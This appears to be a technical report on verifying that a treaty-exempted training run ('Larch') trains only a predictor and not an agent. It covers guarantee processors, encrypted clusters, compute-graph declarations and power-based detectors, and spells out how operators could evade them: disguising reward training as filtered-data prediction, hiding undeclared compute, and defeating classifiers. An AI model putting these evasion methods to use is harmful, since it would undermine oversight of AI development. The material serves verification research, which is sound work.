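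A network card can serve as an interlock, but one card may not cover every connection into the server. Nvidia's NVL72 racks use one network for traffic between accelerators in different racks, a second for storage and the internet, and a third for management. An interlock on the first network alone would miss the training data, which arrives over the second. An exempted run depends on a fixed dataset, so the verifier would need an interlock on every connection that crosses the enclosure.

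### Forming an encrypted cluster

Guarantee processors also need to know which other devices they are exchanging data with. *Technical Options* sets out a procedure for this, which would run before training starts. In Larch, suppose that device 0412 needs to send data to devices 0413 and 0414:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, using their unique identity numbers.
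2. Each guarantee processor reads this list and finds its own recipients. For 0412, these are 0413 and 0414.
3. It obtains the recipients' public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the connections or from a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random encryption key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of this key for each recipient, using that recipient's public key, and sends the copies.
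6. Devices 0413 and 0414 decrypt their copies and can check that 0412 has approval to contact them.
7. They load the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data, and training can begin.

If the operator then connects an undeclared server, the server will receive only scrambled data, because no guarantee processor has sent it a key. It cannot insert data into the run either, because the encryption method, AES-GCM, adds to each message a code that only a holder of the key can produce. The recipients would therefore reject its messages.

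Step 3 determines how much control the verifier has. If an outside authority approves the connections, the verifier can compare all 512 servers with Larch's declaration before the run begins and make the approval expire on 14 February. But a hostile authority could delay the run by withholding approval. A stored table avoids dependence on an outside authority. The chipmaker would normally supply it, but under a treaty each party that monitors production could publish its own table, and outsiders could check that the tables match.

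The procedure gives each sender one key for all its recipients, because training often involves sending the same data to many devices. But an attacker who breaks into 0413 gets 0412's key and can read or forge 0412's messages. To expose forgeries, 0412 could occasionally sign a hash of what it has sent, using its private key, which never leaves the device.

Some network switches save time by adding up the accelerators' proposed parameter changes as the data passes through. These switches also need guarantee processors, because they must decrypt the data to add it up.

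### What the encryption would cost

*Technical Options* gives a rough estimate for an H100. The AES part takes about 50 operations per byte and the authentication code about half as many again, which makes 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple integer operations a second, so the share of its capacity that encryption would take is:

share = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic to encrypt | Gigabytes per second | Operations per second | Share of an H100 | Equivalent number of Larch's 4,096 accelerators |
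|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% | 20 |
| NVLink | 900 | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3% | 140 |
| Memory | 3,000 | 2.25 × 10^14 | 11% | 465 |

The PCIe formula in *Technical Options* mistakenly includes the memory bandwidth, but the stated result of 0.5 per cent is correct for a PCIe bandwidth of 128 gigabytes a second.

These figures roughly indicate the extra energy and circuitry needed, but training would not necessarily slow down by as much. Dedicated hardware could encrypt the data more efficiently than an accelerator. It could also do most of the AES work before the data arrives, so encryption would add very little delay.

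*Technical Options* guesses that developers would ordinarily tolerate a cost increase of 1 or 2 per cent, rising to 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent if top leaders supported it. By that standard, a regulator could require encryption of PCIe and NVLink traffic, but encrypting memory would need a much stronger political commitment. Encrypting memory is less important if the memory is inside the secure enclosure.

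Ansari objects that it is still unclear how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would slow the chip down. The estimate above only partly addresses this objection because it leaves out the slowdown from inspecting the data. The debate over encryption is partly out of date, since Nvidia's newer accelerators already encrypt the links between them, but they still lack an independent processor that controls the keys on a verifier's behalf.

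Authenticating only a random selection of messages would take less computation. Every message would carry what looks like a signature, but only some signatures would be real, and only the two guarantee processors would know which. An attacker who altered many messages would probably alter one with a real signature and be detected. However, this method does not hide the data, and an attacker who needed to change only a few messages might go undetected.

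### Changing the rules

The verifier may need to change the checks with a firmware update, for instance after somebody finds a way to disguise forbidden training. No single party should be able to impose an update, so the guarantee processor accepts one only if at least k of n named parties have signed it.

Suppose n is 5 and k is 4. The guarantee processor hashes the update and checks each signature against the five public keys it stores. It ignores duplicates and unknown signers, and installs the update once it has counted four valid signatures. An update can also change the list of signatories, so a scheme that started with one government could later include several.

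If a rule needs signatures from four of five states, no single state can block it. Aarne and Petrie warn that four states could then collude against the fifth, for example by slowing down a type of chip that mainly the fifth state uses. They expect major states to insist on a veto, which means requiring every state's signature (k = n). Each veto makes changes slower, and the state least worried about AI would effectively decide how strict the rules can be.

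An owner might also refuse to install an update. This matters little if the device only verifies, because each report identifies the firmware and the verifier can reject reports from old versions. To enforce new rules, the scheme needs time-limited operating licences that also specify the oldest firmware the accelerator may use. If the owner doesn't update, the guarantee processor stops the accelerator. A remote stop command would be less reliable, because the owner controls the device's connections and could block the command.

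The length of the licence limits how quickly a new rule can take effect. A three-month licence issued on 10 January would outlast Larch, so the operator could ignore any rule adopted during the run. Dalrymple has suggested sending new rules as often as every ten minutes, partly so governments could respond to an emergency. The updates could arrive through a data diode, a connection that physically carries data in only one direction, so they would not create a new way for the model to leak out.

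Expiry dates also give the signatories leverage over each other, because every device could stop if they fail to agree on the next update. A state that had secretly defeated the guarantee processors on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down its rivals' accelerators. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let fewer parties extend the current rules. But if one signature were enough, a state could publicly approve stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. One remedy would be to keep each party's signing key inside a guarantee processor that will not sign two conflicting versions, though the details need more research.

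Another protection for owners is a baseline ruleset, a set of uses that stay permitted after a licence expires. It might allow small clusters, for example, which would leave a gap in the exemption because a small cluster may be enough to convert a finished predictor into an agent. If the signatories later found a flaw in the baseline, they could not force owners to install a correction.

A binding commitment may suit an exempted run better. Petrie and colleagues describe this as a middle path, in which the operator voluntarily locks its own devices to a rule for a fixed period and cannot unlock them early. The devices can prove to others that they are locked. Larch's operator could lock its 4,096 accelerators to the declared program until 14 February. The verifier would then have enforcement during the run without being able to shut down the operator's data centre. This would work only if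 the operator could not break the enclosure and remove the lock.

### Checking the guarantee processor for backdoors

Both sides have reasons to distrust the guarantee processor. The operator may fear a hidden channel for spying or sabotage, and the verifier may fear a hidden flaw that lets the operator avoid the checks.

The first safeguard is to publish the guarantee processor's design. An accelerator's design is a trade secret, but the guarantee processor can be a simple, separate chip with nothing commercially sensitive in it. Its software could be small enough to verify mathematically, which would take far more work for Nvidia's drivers. Dalrymple cites HACMS, an American military research project of the 2010s, as proof that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs.

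Publishing the chip's design might not be enough to expose a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie point to suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that engineers from rival states should design the chip together and justify every choice to one another.

A factory could still build something different from the published design. Inspectors can check for this by imaging the circuits of randomly chosen chips in detail and comparing them with the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in every thousand. The chance of picking at least one of m altered devices is then 1 − 0.999^m, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 altered devices. If Larch had a guarantee processor for each of its 4,096 accelerators and all of them were altered, the chance would be 98 per cent. With one for each of its 512 servers,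 it would be 40 per cent. A single altered device, which might be enough to steal the model, would almost certainly go untested. These figures assume that inspectors recognise the alteration when they image it. Assigning devices to customers at random would also help, because an operator could not arrange to receive the altered ones.

The designers could also use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Its regular structure makes it easier to inspect. Engineers can arrange the same logic in different ways, which would make it hard for the manufacturer to plant a backdoor in the right place.

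Using several guarantee processors would protect even against a backdoor that nobody could find. Each of two rival blocs could supply one, and the device would lock if their answers differed. Neither bloc could then secretly approve forbidden work, but either could stop the accelerator by making its own processor disagree. If a third processor were added, two that agreed could overrule the other, but the blocs would have to find a third supplier they both trusted. They would also have to trust the part that compares the answers. Aarne and Petrie propose protecting it with an enclosure that both blocs accept, possibly made of several layers from different blocs.

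### Off-switches and performance counters

Ansari compares the guarantee processor with two other ways to meter or limit an accelerator. The first is to spread thousands of off-switches across the chip. Each switch controls a piece of essential circuitry and has an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuitry stops until the switch receives a new signed licence. Each switch needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

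The chip has so many switches that no single failure would free it, but they are exposed all over its surface. A guarantee processor can sit behind one protective boundary, but an attacker who defeats the processor has defeated the whole system.

The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters already on the H100, which record operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power use. A licence could set a maximum for each. Ansari considers this the weakest defence against a determined adversary and recommends it for domestic rules where companies cooperate, but prefers the enclosed guarantee processor for international verification.

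The case for a guarantee processor is even stronger for an exempted run, because it is the only one of the three devices that could read the data and instructions. The other two control the amount of computation and cannot identify its purpose. Off-switches could stop Larch at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but they would still allow an agent to be trained within that budget. Counters might reveal an unusual pattern of activity, but they do not record which data produced each update.

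The simpler devices could still support the guarantee processor. Counters would give it another record to compare with its own, and licences could make undeclared training impractical without switching the accelerators off completely. In one scheme Ansari describes, an accelerator drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. At that speed, Larch's 29 days of computation would take about eight years.

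## Deciding whether the recorded training was prediction or reinforcement learning

Even if every safeguard works, the verifier still has to decide whether the recorded computation trained a predictor or an agent. If the signing keys are still secret, nobody has opened an enclosure, and Larch's guarantee processors have accurately recorded what the accelerators did, then the verifier has a genuine record of a very long series of matrix multiplications, which doesn't directly show what kind of training it was.

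*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes three methods that could help distinguish prediction from reinforcement learning. An automatic scanner would search the operator's unmodified workload for patterns typical of forbidden training. A declared compute graph would list every operation for the guarantee processor to check against the rules. A restricted programming framework would offer only permitted operations. The scanner would require almost no work from the operator, while the framework would require the operator to rewrite its software.

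### What existing detectors can distinguish

No published experiment appears to have distinguished pretraining from reinforcement learning using hardware evidence. The detectors built so far only identify whether a chip is training a model, which is easier.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The 867 training runs included image classifiers, language models with up to 70 billion parameters and deliberately disguised training, but none is listed as reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp trained their power detector on ordinary fine-tuning, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector based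 on supply current on the same kind of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the electricity use of training, fine-tuning and inference.

The flexHEG researchers' *Technical Options* lists "whether reinforcement learning is being performed" among the more advanced checks that a later project could develop. It allows at least 10 person-years for exploring such checks, on top of about 24 for the compute graph they would rely on.

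### What a scanner could measure

Reinforcement learning leaves traces in accelerator utilization. *RollPacker* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 accelerators, where generating answers took about 70 per cent of each step. Utilization reached about 80 per cent when generation began, but accelerators with short answers then sat idle until the longest answer was complete. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with one accelerator at zero utilization while another was still working.

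Reinforcement learning alternates between generating text and updating parameters, while next-token training has no generation stage. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that steady use of the chips near their peak could help to identify frontier training. A scanner that relied on this pattern might mistake reinforcement learning for a service that answers customers' questions, because both generate text. A scanner that examined whole training steps might do better, because it could detect the alternation.

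An operator can remove some of these traces. Gholipour describes systems that generate new answers while the accelerators are still training on earlier ones. This fills the idle periods, although some answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model. The operator could also generate the answers on different machines.

Larch's permitted Explainer also writes text of varying length between updates, so a scanner that flagged this pattern would raise a false alarm on the first day.

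The verifier could instead record how the approved program behaves and flag anything different. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it difficult to classify a state's chip activity from outside measurements such as power, but more feasible if the state grants temporary access to its code. Kimpson's detector learns only from permitted work, so it needs no examples of violations, but the permitted work in that experiment was inference and idle time. Nobody appears to have tested whether the method could distinguish an approved training program from a slightly altered one.

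A scanner could use more than physical measurements. *Technical Options* suggests running a language model on site to review the instructions sent to the accelerators, together with usage statistics. This is more promising for an exempted run than measuring power, because the instructions may include the calculation that turns a reward into an update.

### False alarms and missed violations

Even a fairly accurate scanner would raise many false alarms in a large cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which used 30-second windows, wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of non-training samples. A future detector of reinforcement learning with the same error rate would produce about 12.6 million false alarms in 35 days if the verifier applied it separately to every 30-second window on each of Larch's 4,096 accelerators.

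Combining several readings would help. Kimpson's monitor, for example, raises an alarm only when it flags three of five consecutive windows. But combining readings works best when errors are random, and Larch's Explainer could cause the same error at every step.

Resolving a false alarm might require the operator to reveal its real program. *Technical Options* suggests that the operator could instead provide a minimal example of a different, permitted workload that triggers the same alarm. For instance, Larch's operator might train a tiny Explainer on public text. This would prove that permitted work can trigger the alarm, but not that it did so in Larch.

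If the verifier makes the scanner less sensitive, the scanner will miss more violations. An operator with a copy of the scanner could also keep modifying a forbidden program until it passed. The modified program would probably run more slowly, but an operator who badly wanted an agent might accept that.

### Secret classifiers and open rules

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later, with five rounds in which they improved first the evasion methods and then the classifier.

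In the last round, the evader had the classifier's internal details. One tactic was to run a copy of the classifier during training and switch to other work whenever the copy put the probability of training at 30 per cent or higher. The tactics in this round achieved up to 94 per cent evasion. Once the classifier had learned from examples of an attack, it detected that attack every time. Against types of attack missing from its examples, its average detection rate was between 43 and 87 per cent.

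A verifier would therefore want to keep the classifier secret, but a treaty makes this difficult. A state would have to let some of its most valuable machines run a program it could not read, so it could not rule out that the program was spying or had a hidden rule that unfairly flagged the state's work. *Technical Options* also says that keeping the classifier secret from a state would probably be hard, and that some agreements would need an open mechanism.

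It proposes a partial solution, in which the verifier periodically updates the classifier and rescans old logs with it. An operator who fooled the January version could not be sure of fooling the June version. This should deter a company that fears a later penalty, but it offers little protection against a state that only needs its agent by June. A treaty could perhaps require the verifier to publish each version after replacing it, so the other side could at least check later whether the rules had been fair.

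An on-site language model would raise the same difficulty, because an operator with a copy could test disguises on it in private.

### Declaring the compute graph

A compute graph lets the verifier check a list of operations instead of guessing from patterns. Each entry identifies an operation, the blocks of data it used and the block it produced. The graph also includes transfers between accelerators, so the verifier can trace a change in the model back to its causes. *Technical Options* recommends that ambitious research focus on this method, because it would preserve more privacy than a manual audit and be harder to fool than a scanner.

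In a static declaration, the operator supplies the complete graph before the run. The guarantee processor checks the graph against the rules, then confirms that the accelerators follow it. It can therefore reject a forbidden program before the program does any training. Larch's Predictor suits this approach if it performs the same operations on every batch.

Static declarations work less well when the computation depends on the data. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token goes through only some parts of the network, and the token determines which parts. Larch's explanations cause the same difficulty because their length varies. The operator could avoid this by always generating a fixed number of tokens, such as 500, and ignoring everything after the explanation ended, but that would waste computation.

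Rice's theorem also limits what anyone can learn by analysing a program before it runs. It implies that no method can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a particular property. A regulator could reduce this problem by accepting only simple programs with a fixed number of steps.

In a dynamic declaration, the operator reports each operation as the machines perform it. The log then contains only what happened, so the verifier does not have to consider every path the program might have taken. But a violation may be under way before anyone detects it.

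*Technical Options* suggests checking the graph periodically, for instance whenever the operator saves a copy of the model. Larch saves a copy about every three and a half hours and performs 2 × 10^22 FLOP between saves. In the earlier example, half that much was assumed to be enough to turn a predictor into an agent, so the verifier should check more often than every save.

### Recomputing single operations

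The operator writes the declaration, so the guarantee processor also needs to test whether it is true. It can do this by recomputing a random part of each result. When an accelerator multiplies two matrices, each number in the result depends on only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. The guarantee processor can recompute a number from that row and column without repeating the whole multiplication.

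*Verde* (2025) uses a similar idea to settle disputes between two parties who claim to have performed the same training step. Its graph covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the parameter update, with the operations in an agreed order. A referee finds the first operation on which the parties disagree and recomputes only that one. This can take the referee about 100 times less work than repeating the entire step.

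Recomputation would make it difficult to hide a reward in the arithmetic. If the operator declared that every text in a batch had a weight of 1 but secretly applied rewards to a tenth of them, about a tenth of the numbers would not match the declared weights at the step where the program turns errors into corrections. Checking fifty of those numbers at random would find at least one mismatch with a probability of 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 per cent. The operator would therefore do better to declare the weights truthfully and disguise their purpose.

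These checks require access to everything that affects the result. If an accelerator has internal state that the guarantee processor cannot read, a correct recomputation might give a different result.

### The size of the log

The log becomes very large when many accelerators work together. *Technical Options* estimates that each accelerator would produce 10 kilobytes of log data a second, assuming that it performs about ten operations a second and that each operation takes a kilobyte to describe. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 gigabyte a second.

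The estimate may also be too low. Larch takes about eight seconds per training step, so ten operations a second would allow only about 80 per step. If an accelerator handled ten layers of the model and each layer needed ten operations, the forward pass alone would take 100. Describing repeated sequences only once would make the log smaller again.

*Technical Options* explains how the guarantee processors could count FLOP without sharing the full log:

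1. Every message between accelerators carries a list of the sources that may have influenced its data, with an operation count for each.
2. The recipient adds any new sources to its own list.
3. If a source is already there, the recipient keeps the higher count, so it does not count the same work twice.

A list of a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes. It could also include hashes of data from outside the cluster, which would help the verifier find undeclared inputs.

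Such a list would not identify reinforcement learning in Larch. After a few steps, the Explainer's text has influenced almost every parameter, as the declaration allows. The verifier needs to know how it did so, and in particular what determined each sample's weight. The guarantee processors would have to search for this calculation in their own parts of the graph and follow it across devices. O'Gara and colleagues identify the related open problem of verifying a dataset when only some of the accelerators handle the input data.

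### Restricting the programming framework

A restricted framework lets the operator use the accelerators only through a limited set of functions. For Larch, these might load a batch from the declared dataset, calculate the prediction loss, generate an explanation and update the parameters. No function would accept a reward from elsewhere. This is the most direct way to implement the whitelist of training methods that Scher and colleagues proposed for their treaty.

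The method should produce few false alarms because the operator cannot write most forbidden programs. It also makes simple facts easy to check. For example, if the operator has to enter the number of layers to create a model, the verifier does not need to infer it from memory patterns.

The framework would need careful design, since ordinary training features can act as rewards. Developers often make the program ignore certain tokens by using a mask, which multiplies each token's loss by 1 or 0. If the operator could change the mask during the run, they could have the model write several answers and then mask out the bad ones. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, could also act as a reward if the operator could raise it for selected batches. The declaration should therefore fix the rules for the mask and the learning rate before the run starts.

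*Technical Options* suggests adapting an existing software framework such as PyTorch, which would be easier than writing a new one. But the developers of an existing framework may not have designed every part to resist attack, and one flaw could let the operator bypass the restrictions. Ideally, the framework would also support several kinds of accelerator.

A restricted framework could slow research because developers would need approval for each new training method. This is less of a problem during an exempted run, since the declaration already fixes the program. Deciding beforehand which functions to include would be harder, because Scientist AI is still under development and nobody can yet give a definitive list of those it needs.

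### Applying the methods to Larch

The table compares three versions of Larch. In the first, the Predictor learns from ordinary recorded text by next-token training. The second uses the same program, but its dataset consists of answers that an agent wrote in December and that were then filtered by reward. In the third, the model writes its own answers during the run, and a reward determines how much each answer changes the parameters. The table also includes the permitted Explainer because it closely resembles the third version.

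| Training | Permitted? | Scanner | Compute graph | Restricted framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on recorded text | Yes | Steady training | Equal weights on declared records | Allows it |
| Next-token training on filtered answers | No | Looks the same as ordinary next-token training | Looks the same as ordinary next-token training | Allows it |
| Explainer scored by the Predictor | Yes | Alternating generation and updates | Weights depend on declared records | Allows it if the framework has a suitable function |
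| Model's own answers weighted by a reward | No | May look the same as the Explainer | Weights depend on a checking program or outside result | Blocks it |

A scanner might separate the third version of Larch from the first, but it could easily confuse it with the Explainer. The compute graph is much better at distinguishing them because it can show where the weights came from. Suppose that Larch scores an explanation by how much it helps the Predictor to predict a record. The calculation would follow this path:

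explanation → Predictor's probability for a declared record → weight → parameter change

In the forbidden version, the path would be:

answer → result from a checking program or simulated environment → weight → parameter change

The last part of the calculation can be identical in prediction and reinforcement learning. An accelerator multiplies a gradient by a weight in the same way whether the weight measures predictive accuracy or success in a simulated negotiation. Petrie and colleagues think that hardware records could in principle show whether a developer used reinforcement learning, but doubt that knowing this alone would be very useful. They are right in Larch's case, because the exemption depends on what the reward measures.

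Checking programs may run on the host processor, in which case the accelerator's graph would show only a number arriving from the host. The verifier could treat every such number as undeclared outside data, or require that the accelerators calculate all the weights.

Larch's declaration could then include a rule precise enough for a guarantee processor to apply, such as "every weight on generated text must be calculated from the Predictor's probability for a record in the declared dataset". If the rule proved too hard to check automatically, an inspector could examine the detailed records in a controlled room. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might eventually do the inspection and reveal only its conclusion.

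An operator could still satisfy the rule by putting the goal into the dataset. If many records contained the sentence "The customer approved the reply", explanations that make approval more probable would receive higher weights, so the Explainer could learn to write persuasive replies. The graph would correctly show that every weight came from a declared record.

### When the reward is already in the data

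The version of Larch trained on filtered answers defeats all three methods because the reward has done its work before the run begins. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows why the arithmetic can look so innocent. It writes the objective for training on positively rewarded text as:

J = Σ μ(τ) R(τ) log π(τ)

Here τ is a text, μ(τ) is how often it occurs in the data, R(τ) is its reward and π(τ) is the probability the model assigns to it. The frequency and the reward appear only as a product, so an operator can get the same effect by increasing either one.

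Suppose an agent writes answer A, which earns a reward of 3, and answer B, which earns a reward of 1. A reinforcement learning program could multiply A's gradient by 3 and B's by 1. An operator could get the same update by putting three copies of A and one of B in a batch and giving each copy a weight of 1. The chips would then perform ordinary next-token training, and a verifier who recomputed any step would confirm that they had.

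Copies cannot represent a negative reward, because a dataset cannot contain fewer than zero copies of an answer. This may not be a serious limitation. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) argues that, under simplifying assumptions about errors in mathematics problems, training only on a model's correct answers approximates a standard reinforcement learning update. However, the operator cannot generate new answers after every step, because the declared dataset is fixed.

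To detect filtered answers, the verifier must audit the data. *Technical Options* proposes that an auditor inspect samples, check their sources and certify the hash of human-written data. Requiring human-written data is too strict for Larch, whose contextualized records may legitimately quote AI systems. The audit must instead establish whether somebody selected the records to promote a goal. Bengio and colleagues require that the dataset not be "adversarially curated", but no chip can check this.

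An auditor may not be able to tell from the dataset either whether the training was prediction or reinforcement learning. A collection of correct answers could come from a textbook or from an agent whose failures the operator deleted. The best evidence of filtering is the rejected answers, which are missing from the dataset. The verifier would have to look for them, and for signs of the computation that produced them, on the machines the operator used in December.

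## Finding undeclared work and hidden inputs on the licensed cluster

The operator could also do undeclared work on the licensed machines between 11 January and 14 February, while Larch is running. If every entry in Larch's record is true and the verifier has recomputed every step, the verifier knows that the cluster performed the declared 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but not what it did with the rest of its capacity. The six spare days in the declaration would be enough for about 8 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 per cent of top speed, which is 80 times the amount assumed in the earlier example to turn a predictor into an agent.

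Finding accelerators at unregistered sites requires a different method. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) proposes using the electricity grid's meters to look for them.

### Readings from inside and outside the chip

On the licensed cluster, the verifier could start with the built-in readings that Rahman and Tajdari used for their classifier. They collected these once a second over 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. When they trained the classifier on eight types and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99 per cent accurate every time, so a regulator might not need a new detector for each new chip.

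The method works partly because training uses more energy than inference, which means running a finished model to answer queries. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it, because training requires a backward pass. An operator can spread this extra computation out or slow it down, but cannot train the model without it.

The readings come from the operator's own machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the operator's software could invent them or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore depends on extra hardware protection for the counters, signed readings, and a secure boot process for the monitoring software.

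A verifier who doesn't trust the chip can measure it from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200. The probe senses the current's magnetic field, so its readings never pass through the operator's software. If the verifier owns and protects the probe, the operator can change the readings only by changing the work the chip does.

Each recording lasted five seconds, at 10 million readings a second. The main set of 930 recordings covers 17 open language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. The classifier was 97 per cent accurate on models missing from its training examples. The parameter update was the easiest part of training to recognise. It shows up as a brief dip in power, when the chip is probably limited by the speed of its memory.

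Another 680 recordings contain disguised training. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A classifier was tested on each of the four disguises after learning from the other three. It caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the hardest one 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but adding a rule to detect the parameter update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

An outside probe requires physical access to the accelerators, and probably inspectors who stay on site. A state might refuse both.

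### A detector that learns only the permitted work

Those classifiers need examples of training, while Kimpson's detector learns only from recordings of permitted work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a language model with 168 million parameters. On the test day, the GPU answered queries but switched to training 192 times, for between 5 seconds and 4 minutes each time. Kimpson excluded four of these because the recording cut them short. The detector caught the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

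An alarm from this detector means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The detector reacted the same way to ordinary training, disguised training, computation unrelated to AI, and even a training run that discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. This kind of alarm suits an exempted run, because any undeclared work on the cluster would contradict the declaration.

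### Measuring the whole data centre

The verifier would need 4,096 probes to put one on every accelerator in Larch. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* proposes a meter on the whole facility's power supply. In a large training run, the accelerators all compute at the same time and then all exchange their results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. The detector looks for a rhythm that persists over five minutes, even if its speed drifts. The meter only needs to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

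The results come from simulated power data because the researchers had no measurements from a real facility. When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector found at least 96 per cent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute periods. The researchers then tested eight ways of disguising training, and only one often worked. Its strongest version hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods.

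Longer monitoring made this disguise less effective. Over a full day, the detector caught at least 87 per cent of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In a small training experiment, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 per cent, or by 81 per cent after the researchers tuned the training settings for it.

A rhythm in the power supply isn't proof of training, because a chip's own power controller or a large batch of queries can also cause one. Batteries that smooth a data centre's demand could remove the rhythm, so the verifier would need to place its meter between the batteries and the accelerators.

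### When the permitted work is itself training

These experiments differ from an exempted run in several ways:

| Experiment | Hardware | Largest model trained | Permitted work | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1 to 8 GPUs at a time | 70 billion parameters | Inference, non-AI work and idle time | Adapted to the detector |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 21 billion | Inference, non-AI work and idle time | Used four fixed disguises |
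| Kimpson | One H200 | 168 million | Inference and idle time | Used five fixed disguises |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated facility | None at facility scale | Mainly inference | Knew how the detector worked |

The most serious difference is that some training is permitted on this cluster. A detector that checks whether the accelerators are training would raise an alarm throughout Larch. The facility study acknowledges that its method would also detect permitted training. Larch's steps take about eight seconds, so their main rhythm would be slower than any the detector currently looks for. The verifier could extend the search to slower rhythms, identify Larch's, and then look for a second one, but the study did not test this.

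Kimpson's approach is easier to adapt. The verifier would record Larch's approved program and use those recordings as the reference for permitted work. However, this would deliberately put training into the reference, which made the detector fail in Kimpson's tests.

The detector used 340 five-second recordings of permitted work to set its alarm threshold. Adding 18 recordings of training raised the threshold so far that the detector missed all of one hidden training run. It gave no extra alarms on permitted work, so a verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong. In a separate test, Kimpson added training to the examples from which the detector learned what permitted work looks like. When full training made up 7 per cent of these examples, the detector no longer flagged a new run of the same kind. Larch's reference would consist almost entirely of training.

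The verifier could check for this failure by secretly running an undeclared job of its own and seeing whether the detector flags it. The test job must closely resemble the cheating the verifier fears. Kimpson's detector flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training even when it missed the hidden run, so a test using ordinary training would have given false reassurance. For Larch, a better test would be the approved program with one small change, such as replacing the prediction score with a reward.

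The reference recordings must also be clean, with nothing else running alongside the permitted work. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness them and spread them over several days. In one rough check, comparison with a reference from a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work when the GPU did it on other days. Recomputing Larch's steps would not prove that a recording was clean, because it would confirm only that Larch's work took place. The verifier could instead record the program on its own H100s, but this would work only if the pattern carried over from one chip to another.

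### How much computation a power meter could miss

If the permitted and forbidden work are both training, the verifier could estimate the amount of computation from the energy used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out.

Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies. Measurements on an A100 ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the number format. For 16-bit arithmetic alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The verifier has to accept an energy total that would be normal if the declared operations each used a lot of energy. If they actually used less, the operator can use the difference for undeclared work.

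Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. With 16-bit declared work on an A100, their measurements give this upper limit on hidden work, as a fraction of capacity:

min[2.13h + 0.26, 2(1 − h)]

The energy limit, 2.13h + 0.26, rises with h because more declared work can mask more hidden work. The space limit, 2(1 − h), falls because less of the machine is free. The factor of 2 is there because hidden 8-bit operations can run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The worst case is h = 0.42, where the two limits are equal. At that point, the meter could not rule out hidden work totaling about 1.16 times what the machine could do in the whole period at its declared precision.

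This limit is deliberately pessimistic, partly because the lowest-energy operations in the measurements only multiplied zeros, which is not useful work. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran a real demonstration, in which they matched an honest run and a cheating run to do the same declared work and use the same total energy. The cheating run did extra work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

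For Larch, h is about 0.33. If the A100 figures applied to H100s, the limit would be 0.96 of the cluster's capacity, or about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is three times Larch's budget.

If the verifier could repeat the declared work on its own chips and also knew the operator's clock speed, the limit would fall to 0.34 in the worst case. It would fall to 0.071 if the hidden work used as much energy as the language-model layers in the experiments, and to 0.059 if the verifier also had a better estimate of the chip's background power use. However, no deployable method can yet read the clock speed reliably, and without that reading, repeating the work leaves the limit near 1.

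Even 5.9% of Larch's capacity is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, around 70 times the 10^22 FLOP in the earlier example. So a power meter with all this supporting information might rule out a second run as large as Larch, but not the conversion of a finished predictor into an agent.

### False alarms on thousands of accelerators

Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one GPU. If that rate carried over to 10,000 GPUs, the verifier would receive:

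10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour

Larch's 4,096 accelerators would produce about 465 an hour, or 390,000 over 35 days. Inspectors could investigate only a tiny fraction of them.

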